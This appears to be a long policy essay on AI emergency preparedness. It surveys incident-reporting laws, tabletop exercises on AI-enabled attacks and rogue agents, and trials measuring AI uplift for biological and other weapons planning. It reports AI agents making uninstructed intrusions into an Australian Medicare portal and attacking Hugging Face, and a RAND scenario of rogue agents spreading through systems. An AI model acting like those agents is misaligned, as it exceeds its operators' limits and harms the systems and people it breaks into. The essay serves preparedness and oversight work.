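California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The state can't order a company to make a particular repair, but it can penalise one that breaks its own framework. If a company's framework promised to repair faults found in government exercises within 90 days, the state could enforce that promise, although the company could later amend the framework if it published its reasons. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may know as little about the repairs as they did after TOPOFF.

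New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies to reporting an incident, not to repairing the cause.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and must report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, it can ask a company to reduce the risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million in the example above.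 The Commission therefore has the most power to act on a fault found in an American exercise, but it would first have to learn of the fault, and the American organisers would probably keep their report private.

The White House accord, which no court can enforce, adds a board committee at each company. The committee could take responsibility for fixing the problems an exercise finds, but it would answer to the company's shareholders, not to the exercise's organisers.

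Some faults involve both the company and the government. OpenAI could not make Services Australia check its mailbox more often, and Services Australia could not make OpenAI search its records sooner. Each could fix its own part while the other's remained unfixed, as happened with federal departments before 2007. A law that applied only to companies would not get the agency to check its mailbox more often.

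Organisers could deal with much of this before an exercise by making repairs a condition of taking part. The company and each agency would sign an agreement that names an executive or official with a budget for repairs, sets a date for each repair, and lets evaluators return to test it. To test whether the slow search of records has improved, evaluators could plant another harmless trace six months later and see whether staff find it in a day. A company that expects an embarrassing result might then decline to take part, and organisers would have to weigh that loss against the risk of a well-attended exercise whose findings nobody has to act on.

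## AI exercises held since 2024

Companies and government agencies were rehearsing AI emergencies together two years before OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face. Every publicly known exercise with AI as its main subject has been a discussion, in which no agency ran a real command centre or sent out a crew.

### Exercises with AI companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024. According to CISA, the first lasted four hours and brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. Staff from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies met officials from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Departments of Defense and Justice. They worked through how they would share information after a security incident in a system that uses AI. With less than five minutes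 per person, they had time to learn whom to contact but not to settle many disagreements.

In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook on how companies and agencies should work together on such incidents. CISA published the finished version in January 2025. This order made sense because the first exercise supplied material for the playbook and the second tested it on people who would have to use it. In TOPOFF 3, by contrast, many players first struggled with the new national response plan during the full-scale exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* gives the goals of both exercises and the first scenario but no findings, so outsiders can't tell what the second exercise changed in the draft.

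The first scenario also covered only one kind of AI incident, which a vice-president of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described as "the compromise of a critical AI system". The AI system was the target, whereas in 2026 OpenAI's agents were the intruders. A developer that has been hacked wants help and has good reason to call the government, but one whose own agent has broken into someone else's computers has to admit it, and its lawyers may want to discuss the incident before the company reports it.

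The US Army has used tabletop exercises mainly to find tools. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, written by the Army's press office, describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft discussed a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders could respond. They had to identify existing AI products that would help. The general in charge of Army Cyber Command noted 19 points for improvement, and the Army planned to try out promising tools within 30 to 90 days. That is much faster than any follow-up to TOPOFF, although trying out software is easier than getting several departments to change their procedures. Some of the executives worked for companies that sell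 such tools, so they had a reason to favour them.

Local responders took part in at least one AI exercise. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a meeting with Fairfax County, Virginia, on 30 January 2025, where public-safety agencies, federal officials and AI experts discussed how people could use existing AI tools to delay emergency services or shut them down for long periods. The centre's director concluded that the threat was growing faster than preparedness. His organisation campaigned for stronger AI safety rules, and its account gives no specific findings on the county's emergency services, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform.

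### Exercises on engineered viruses

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear, biological and other technological dangers, ran a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the scenario, in which an extremist group poses as a biotechnology start-up to buy the materials it needs, uses AI design tools to help engineer a virus, and releases it in a fictional country. This is a harm chain because the later steps require the materials obtained through deception.

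The story had three parts, which the organisers called moves:

- **July 2026:** 54,712 people have caught the virus and 821 have died. Investigators suspect a deliberate release.
- **August 2026:** The number of cases has passed 360,000 and the number of deaths is close to 10,000. Investigators identify the group and confirm that it used AI tools.
- **August 2027:** More than 850 million people have caught the virus and more than 60 million have died. Distribution of a vaccine begins.

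Deaths per 100 cases rise from 1.5 in the first move to 7 in the last, presumably partly because deaths lag behind infections, as they did in the simulated plague in Denver in 2000. Officials who relied on the first figures would have badly underestimated how deadly the virus was.

The 14 players were senior figures in AI, biotechnology, security and public health. In the last move, they acted as an international commission and rated ways to prevent a repeat. They preferred managed access, in which developers check users' identities and purposes before letting them use the most powerful biological design tools. They were less confident about tools that screen their own designs for danger, and one player thought current versions "aren't very good".

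The players also judged the scenario realistic, and none wanted to wait and see. Severance and colleagues present these as findings, but people who accept an invitation to an exercise on AI and pandemics are likely to be worried already. Some players cited the DNA synthesis industry's voluntary screening of customers and orders as a model for others, and two of the 14 worked for Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA. They may well be right about the screening, since they know it best, but the same view would have been more convincing from people with no stake in it.

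RAND, a non-profit research institution, has run a longer series of exercises on crises caused by very advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on one scenario, with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI system generated, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

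Organisers of a national exercise can't run one scenario ten times, as Shenk and colleagues did. A disagreement that arises in a single run may reflect the personalities in the room. Shenk and colleagues report that participants' recommendations consistently depended on how they answered the same few questions, so those questions probably matter to people with similar jobs. Ten runs with people from other backgrounds might have produced different questions.

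### Rogue agents and misused models

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) bases its findings on four runs of a RAND exercise. Players formed a simulated Principals Committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyber-attack by rogue AI agents. Many players thought existing capabilities would be insufficient. They thought that if the culprit really was a rogue agent, it might have spread through so many systems that an effective response would be nearly impossible. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber-attacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan prepared before such a crisis.

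A later RAND scenario, on "societal warfare", combined more fields. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven two-hour games that RAND researchers ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China uses an online influence campaign to exploit Americans' anger about job losses and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage quickly enough to act. They also expected that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

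RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, on table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in each exercise. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large numbers of cyber-attacks.

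In the first turn, the officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, although the state had funded the company and would have to admit its own failure. In the second turn, the organisers had a competitor release an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone could download and run on their own computers. Restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop the criminals. An exercise with only one turn might have left officials believing that controlling one company was enough.

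### Comparison with the national exercises

The table compares the AI exercises with the TOPOFF series and the 2011 earthquake exercise. A dash marks a figure missing from the organisers' public summaries.

| Exercise | Kind | Domains joined | Surprise | Players | Operated or talked | Repairs assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF series, 2000–2007 | Full-scale | Biology, chemistry and radiation, mostly as separate attacks | Partial in 2000, little in 2003 | More than 6,500 in 2000; more than 10,000 in 2005 | Operated | 54 actions after TOPOFF 4; no shared system before it |
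| National Level Exercise 2011 | Functional, with seminars, a workshop and tabletops | Earthquake damage to many services | Little, after months of work on the same earthquake | More than 4,000 federal employees | Command centres operated | Departments monitored their own |
| CISA, 2024 (two exercises) | Tabletop | Computer security | None apparent | More than 50 in the first | Talked | None published; lessons fed the playbook |
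| Fairfax County, 2025 | Tabletop | AI threats to emergency services | None apparent | – | Talked | None published |
| NTI and Munich Security Conference, 2025 | Tabletop | Deception of suppliers and biology | Story unfolded in three moves | 14 | Talked | No; four general recommendations |
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | Tabletop, four runs | Cyber-attacks on many systems | Players had to judge who was responsible | – | Talked | No; three priorities |
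| RAND, Viral Uplift | Tabletop, ten runs | Biology and an international arms race | – | 119 | Talked | No; proposed capabilities |
| RAND, Societal Warfare | Game, seven runs | Influence campaigns, hacking and physical attacks | Players had to judge who was responsible | – | Talked | No; six recommendations |
| RAND Europe, three countries | Tabletop, three sessions | Cyber-attacks and control of AI models | New model in the second turn | 45 to 60 in total | Talked | No; six priorities |
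| US Army, April 2026 | Tabletop | Cyber-attacks in a military crisis | None apparent | 14 executives, plus officials | Talked | 19 points noted; trials planned |

The player numbers for the AI exercises add up to roughly 250 people, about as many people as TOPOFF 3 had organisations.

Most of the players in the RAND exercises played officials more senior than themselves. In 1998 the Senate complained that top officials rarely took part in exercises, and a tabletop in which someone else plays the Secretary of Defense does not fix that problem. Planners can still use it to list decisions that the real Secretary would face.

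### Disputes over attribution, thresholds and the kind of threat

In the Robot Insurgency runs, the players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. A threat of retaliation might deter a government but would probably do nothing to stop a rogue agent, and acting on the wrong guess could start a second crisis. The players therefore thought it essential to identify the attacker quickly. The source of the attack on Hugging Face was unclear at first, which supports their view.

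The NTI exercise avoided this dispute because the organisers named the culprits in the second move. That was reasonable in a discussion about preventing misuse, but it meant the players never had to act while several explanations were still possible.

The European officials argued instead about when a wave of AI-enabled cyber-attacks becomes a national crisis rather than routine work for the security services. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear triggers, players spent time debating what they faced when they could have been responding. A government could agree on a trigger beforehand, such as three hospitals losing their records on the same day. An attack on two hospitals and a water company would not meet that trigger, but ministers could still declare a crisis, and a precise trigger would give a duty officer something to act on at night.

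The players in Viral Uplift disagreed about whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats, and those who gave different answers recommended different policies. Suppose a health department can handle five outbreaks a year. With AI as a force multiplier, it might face ten outbreaks of familiar diseases, and hiring more staff would help. Extra staff would help much less if AI were a game changer, because the department might then face a single outbreak of a disease for which it has no test or treatment.

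Most of the NTI players thought AI was both making it easier to develop weapons and increasing the harm that the most skilled groups could do. However, some argued that physical obstacles remain, because developing weapons still takes equipment, materials and practical skill gained only in a laboratory. One player thought states had little need for AI because they already have the experts. Another expected AI to help non-state groups mostly with attack and governments mostly with defence.

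There is now some evidence from real hacking incidents. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned of tools that use AI to automate parts of an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency's view that the tools do not change attackers' tactics or the weaknesses they target, but let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. This is stronger evidence for the force-multiplier view than an opinion from a tabletop exercise, because CISA had responded to numerous incidents, though it did not say how many. The warning does not cover biology, and it applies only to the tools attackers use today.

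Faster attacks can also make defenders' existing procedures fail, even if the attackers' methods are old. MeriTalk cites research by Elastic, a software company, which found that attackers used stolen passwords and similar credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. If a manager has to approve every decision to disconnect a computer, and takes 13 minutes, the approval will usually come too late. Elastic sells security products, so it has an interest in making the problem sound urgent.

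### What talk cannot show

A discussion is quite good at showing that a plan is missing. If 15 senior officials can't name the person who declares a national cyber crisis, the gap is clear without a simulated attack. So it is a solid finding that the European officials had no agreed thresholds and no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was.

Showing that a plan works is much harder in a discussion. Kathy Hsu's FedScoop column *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) makes a similar point about written cyber-security assessments, which can't establish whether defences and response procedures will work together during an attack. The players at CISA's first exercise could agree that a company would inform the agency promptly, but they couldn't find out whether it would. OpenAI took part in that exercise and was still slow to notice and report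 the Medicare intrusion in 2026.

Organisers also supply facts that real officials would have to find. In the European sessions, the government depended on what FlowGPT's fictional developer disclosed, and the organisers decided how cooperative that developer was. The sessions show how officials react to an unhelpful company, but not how helpful a real one would be.

Discussion games also compress time. The players in Societal Warfare struggled to identify the attacker within two hours, but real investigators might succeed. They would have days, computer records and suspects to work with, though also other emergencies and tired colleagues. While a game can show that players disagree about the clues they receive, it can't show how long real clues would take to arrive.

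Some of these gaps would take little effort to close. For example, CISA could call the contacts on its list late on a Sunday and record who answers. This would test whether they can be reached outside working hours, which an exercise with 50 people in a conference room can't test.

### Government action after the summer of 2026

The incidents of June and July gave governments an obvious reason to rehearse. *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that former officials and security experts expected similar accidents in government networks because of old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI. But no US government exercise on AI between August and November 2026 is publicly known. The latest known exercises involving AI took place in July, when members of Congress played the war game about Taiwan and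 the National Guard held Cyber Shield.

The government published guidance instead. In October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They range from technical controls to informing victims and the government. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they also include drills, severity scores for incidents and independent auditors. A developer that had followed them would have rehearsed its own response and might well have told Australia sooner.

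However, the guidance covers only some of the incidents that the exercises simulated. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count, because nobody appears to have told the agents to carry it out. Criminals' use of FlowGPT would not, nor would a terrorist group's use of an AI system to plan a poisoning. The guidance therefore prepares companies better for accidents like those of the summer than for deliberate harm.

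Responsibility within the government has also shifted. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force began work in October on a 120-day timetable and told AI companies to report incidents. CISA, which practised responding to such incidents with developers in 2024, is not part of the group. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) cites experts who say the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA.

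MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises* reports that in October CISA was about to launch a tabletop programme to help infrastructure operators isolate damaged systems and restore services. The programme isn't specific to AI, but operators such as water companies have to do much the same after any serious cyber-attack, so it could help them prepare for an AI-enabled one.

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have been privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI system damages banks, telecommunications or power and water supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays reporting by Axios. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said that it doesn't treat them as inevitable. One theme is how to educate Congress after a major incident. The companies have good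 reason to prepare for that, but an exercise they run alone can't test whether a government office would understand their warning, and they have no obligation to share what they learn.

### Proposals for AI emergency preparedness

The best-known proposals call for more exercises but not a national one. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined three scenarios: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They recommended that the US government set up an AI emergency unit, a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and plans with triggers for activating them. They also recommended regular drills to ensure that the response "works in a real crisis", with officials updating the plans after each one.

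Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended regular tabletop exercises for government, companies and non-profits. They also recommended that AI companies help update CISA's playbooks, and called for a standing process to review incidents and learn from them. Unlike Wasil and colleagues, they explicitly asked for tabletops. These suit their stated purpose of strengthening connections between the people who would respond to an incident, who can get to know each other in a conference room.

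Wasil and colleagues set a more demanding goal, although a drill as FEMA defines it would involve only one organisation. They point out that an AI emergency could cut across departments, and they call for clearer responsibilities between those departments. The government would need a functional or full-scale exercise to find out whether several departments' response would work in a real crisis, but Wasil and colleagues don't specify the kind or size of exercise they recommend.

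Neither set of recommendations names TOPOFF as a model or calls for a national-scale exercise, and neither do the main recommendations from the NTI and RAND exercises. This is a little surprising from Wasil and colleagues, who draw on counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness, the two fields TOPOFF combined. Cost is a plausible reason, since a tabletop takes an afternoon and TOPOFF 3 took almost two years to plan. But a functional exercise, like TOPOFF 3's command post exercise, would be a step up from a tabletop and much cheaper than a full-scale exercise.

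## What an exercise can measure about an AI-enabled attack

A functional exercise could show whether several departments can handle an AI-enabled attack together, but not how likely the attack is. Capability tests can help estimate that likelihood, but they don't show how well the departments would respond. Both kinds of evidence can inform a calculation of expected harm, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the harm it would cause given the response.

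### Expected harm

Expected harm, as before, is probability multiplied by loss. For one attempt at a four-step attack, the probability is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

Each p is conditional on the steps before it, so p₃ is the chance that a group completes step 3 once it has completed steps 1 and 2. The numbers below are invented, and the arithmetic is the same whatever the steps are.

| Step | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio |
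|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whole chain | 0.005 (0.5%) | 0.036 (3.6%) | 7.2 |

Suppose a successful attack causes a loss of 100 units, which could stand for deaths or money. The expected harm is 0.5 units without AI (0.005 × 100) and 3.6 units with it (0.036 × 100). If an exercise exposes faults in the response and agencies repair them, reducing the loss from a successful attack to 60 units, the expected harm with AI falls to 2.16 units (0.036 × 60).

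Capability tests would provide the table's figures for attackers with AI. The figures for attackers without AI would come from participants in those tests who had only ordinary tools, or from records of past plots. A national exercise that assumes the attack succeeds would provide none of these figures, but it would help to show that the loss could fall from 100 to 60, which no test of an AI system could do.

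The simulated death toll is only partly a result of the exercise, because controllers decide how many patients die. Evaluators can time how long a city takes to hand out antibiotics, and epidemiologists can then use a model of the disease to estimate how many deaths faster distribution would prevent. If the model is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, even if the evaluators' timing is accurate.

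The division between exercises and capability tests has an exception, because AI could also help attackers do more damage after the chain has succeeded, for instance by keeping hospital computers out of action for longer. An exercise could show how much worse patients would fare if the intruders kept returning, but only a capability test could show whether an AI system would enable them to return.

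Annual harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, which neither kind of test measures. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes this number in a model of epidemics started deliberately by one to five people. Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, considered a future AI system that would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and would also help plan an attack. He estimated that, without further safeguards, this system would raise the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

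He estimates that a single epidemic would kill 2.5 million people with or without AI, so the whole increase comes from the probability of an epidemic. But his range for the death toll is 100,000 to 10 million. That range presumably reflects both differences between viruses and how well governments would respond, and exercises could help to reduce the uncertainty about the response.

### The laboratory trial

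Nobody has measured most of the probabilities that a real version of the table would need. The best public evidence on hands-on biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the process of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, without the usual safety filters.

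The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial was too small for such a difficult set of tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

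Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support, and this trial is an example.

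Step 3 of the invented chain has a 10% chance of success without AI. To show how such uncertainty affects the chain, the table below applies the range for a typical task to that step and keeps the other three steps at their values with AI.

| Effect of AI on step 3 | Chance of step 3 | Chance of whole chain | Expected harm if the loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (low end of range) | 0.074 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
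| 1.42 times (central estimate) | 0.142 | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 2.62 times (high end of range) | 0.262 | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| 3 times (the invented chain) | 0.3 | 3.6% | 3.6 |

Uncertainty about this one step changes the expected harm by a factor of about 3.5. The threefold increase in the invented chain is also slightly more than the trial supports. It isn't necessarily too high for today's systems, because the trial used models from mid-2025 and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also tested the tasks separately, and no participant had to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project.

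A reanalysis from November 2026 makes the trial less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that about 21% could do the hands-on part. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so the hands-on success rate could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

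Either way, 12 of the 77 people succeeded at the task, but the step at which the others failed changes. Many had received wrong advice from the AI models on a part of the task that needed no laboratory skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it shows why testers need to know how many people reached each step before they calculate the share who passed it.

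### Newer tests of steps and whole plans

AI helps novices much more with computer work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology tasks (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that AI may help considerably more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A single figure for uplift "in biology" would therefore be misleading for a chain that contains both, because it would overstate AI's help with the laboratory steps or understate its help with the computer steps.

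An AI model may also be able to complete individual steps without being able to combine them. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests how well models plan experiments in molecular cloning, a routine technique for copying pieces of DNA. The models could simulate many individual operations but did not reliably assemble them into a complete design. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a protocol.

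Given ten attempts at each of the 50 protocol tasks, the same model solved 36. If every attempt had had an independent 27% chance of success, it would have solved about 48 (1 − 0.73^10 is about 96%), so some tasks were probably beyond it however often it tried. A chain calculation that treats retries as independent would therefore overestimate how much a persistent attacker gains from trying again. A person would also have to recognise which of the ten designs was right.

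*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a whole chain. The researchers recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used a then-unreleased Amazon model, and others had only public tools. Experts who didn't know which plans had AI help estimated the chance that each step, and the whole plan, would succeed. Rating the whole plan directly lets an expert mark down a plan whose steps look fine separately but don't fit together.

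Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they improved an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The results are useful evidence about planning but weaker evidence about attacks, because nobody carried out the plans and the experts had to guess how each would have gone.

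The comparison group matters as much as the result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of whether an early version of its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing two models is useful to a company deciding whether to release one, but an emergency planner needs to know the total chance that an attack succeeds. If an existing model already brings that chance to 3.6% and a new one raises it to 3.7%, releasing the new model adds little, but the planner should still prepare for 3.7%.

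Some tests now leave out the novice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's newest model can carry out on its own, using harmless stand-in organisms. If an AI system can complete a step without a person's help, a trial that compares novices with and without AI will underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who has the AI do that step. But a simulated laboratory leaves out much of what can go wrong in a real one. Reflection has begun hands-on trials, but no results from such a trial of 2026 models appear to be public.

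### Objections to the division

The part of an exercise in which players try to prevent the attack can help estimate its probability. Analysts in TOPOFF 3 followed the simulated plot for a month, and an exercise that let them stop it would test whether they could break the chain of steps. If police caught a quarter of the groups that got past step 2, before those groups completed step 3, the chance of step 3 would fall from 0.3 to 0.225, and the expected harm from 3.6 to 2.7 units. Righetti's model includes a similar term for plotters whom the authorities catch or stop.

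This objection is correct, and it is a good reason to run more exercises in which players can prevent the attack, but such exercises provide only weak evidence about probability. One exercise can't show whether police would catch one group in four or three in four, because a single result is consistent with almost any success rate. Scriptwriters also create the clues, so an exercise can test how well analysts use them but not whether real attackers would leave any. A group using AI might recruit fewer people who could inform on it, or it might leave a long record of its plans with an AI company.

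Another objection is that the probabilities are too uncertain to multiply. Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to fill in his model. Their typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of people able to make a virus, 100 for the risk of an epidemic and 1,000 for the expected deaths. He also notes that two earlier researchers used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

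Multiplication can also hide how steps affect one another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models computer attacks as chains and acknowledges that treating each step as a complete success or failure leaves out partial results. For example, attackers might get into a network but alert its staff, making every later step harder. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) addresses uncertainty about the values by having experts give a range for each one. A computer then repeatedly draws values from those ranges and multiplies each set to produce a spread of possible risks. The spread shows the uncertainty in the values, but it doesn't correct errors in the structure of the chain.

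Cutting the loss from 100 to 60 removes 40% of the expected harm, whatever the probability of the whole chain. Whether the improvement is worth its price depends on that probability. The better response saves about 0.36 units per attempt if the probability is 0.9%, and about 1.26 if it is 3.1%. If officials measure the loss in money, a repair that costs 0.2 units per attempt is worth buying anywhere in that range, and one that costs 2 units is not, at least for this purpose alone. At 0.8 units, the decision depends on the probability, so officials have a reason to pay for another capability test before they decide.

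Planners can also justifiably rehearse an attack whose likelihood nobody knows. Wasil and colleagues argue that a scenario must be plausible but need not be certain, and that a plausible threat to national security is worth taking seriously. The national exercises have always worked this way. The organisers of TOPOFF 2000 had no reliable probability for a plague attack on Denver, but Colorado's health officials still learned what responding to such an outbreak would require.

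The case for a repair is strongest when it would help in many emergencies. Suppose a paper backup for hospital records would also help during severe storms, which cut off the records in one year out of ten. If the backup reduces the loss from a storm from 20 units to 12, it saves 0.8 units a year on average, even if no AI-enabled attack ever happens. The case is weaker for equipment or training useful only against an AI-enabled attack, or for an exercise that takes money from other exercises, as TOPOFF 3 did in Connecticut. Officials then need at least a rough idea of how likely an attack is, and playing through a vivid scenario won't give them one.

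### Joining the two kinds of test

The following design is an original proposal that does not come from FEMA, a testing institute or any of the works named here, and nobody appears to have tried it. It would use capability tests to limit what an exercise scenario assumes, and use the exercise's results to identify which capabilities are worth testing next.

Before anyone writes an inject, planners and testers would list the steps of the attack and label the evidence for each. The steps of the invented attack might look like this.

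| Step | Chance with AI | Best evidence | Treatment in the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | Repeated trials with people | Attackers succeed |
| 2 | 0.4 | Tests of the AI model alone | Attackers succeed quickly in some runs and slowly in others |
| 3 | 0.3 | Experts' estimates | Attackers succeed, but the events list marks the step "untested" |
| 4 | 0.5 | Records of past attacks; AI makes no difference | Attackers succeed |

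Planners could still include a step labeled "untested", because they may have good reasons to rehearse it. The after-action report would include the label alongside the findings, so anyone who read that an AI-enabled attack overwhelmed six hospitals would also read that nobody had shown step 3 to be possible. Each label would give a date and the names of the models tested, so that planners could see when a result was out of date.

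Testers would have to use harmless stand-ins to measure both the steps and the connections between them. Starting 200 teams at step 1, half of them with AI, would provide very little evidence about the last two steps because few teams would get that far. Of the 100 teams with AI, about 60 would complete step 1, 24 step 2, seven step 3 and four the whole chain. Of the 100 without AI, probably one or none would finish. The laboratory trial had the same difficulty, with only nine people across both groups completing the core tasks.

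Testers could start extra teams at step 3 and give them a finished version of step 2. These teams would probably do worse than teams that had completed step 2 themselves, which would have shown some skill and would understand what they had made. Testers could estimate the difference by running some teams through steps 2 and 3 in sequence. If 30% of the teams that complete step 2 also complete step 3, and 20% of the extra teams do, the extra teams' results need an upward correction.

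Before a large exercise, planners could test the response in ten half-day runs, each with a different group of hospital managers, police, AI company staff and health officials. Five groups, chosen at random, would face the fast attackers and the other five the slow ones. Shenk and colleagues have shown that ten runs of an AI scenario are practical. If each run cost as much as TOPOFF 3's recovery game, the total would be about $4 million.

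The small runs would show which parts of the response repeatedly fail and whether the attackers' speed matters enough for testers to examine step 2 more closely. The large exercise would then focus on what the small runs can't reproduce, such as overloaded telephones and tired staff. Ten groups are enough to expose common faults but not to measure small differences between the two versions.

Each finding would get an owner before the exercise ends:

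- **A response fault**, such as a slow alert, goes to the agency or company whose staff have to change what they do.
- **A dangerous capability** goes to the developer of the AI system.
- **An untested step** that turned out to matter goes to a testing institute, with a date by which it has to report.

Amazon has already shown that the second kind of repair is possible. After its model met the standard for material uplift in the radiological plans, the company changed the model's training and content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the altered model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test. Amazon ran that test itself, on the same kind of planning, so the result is good evidence that the repair worked on the test but weaker evidence that it would work against determined attackers. An outside institute could repeat the test. As with other faults inside AI companies,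 the developer would have to agree to such repairs beforehand.

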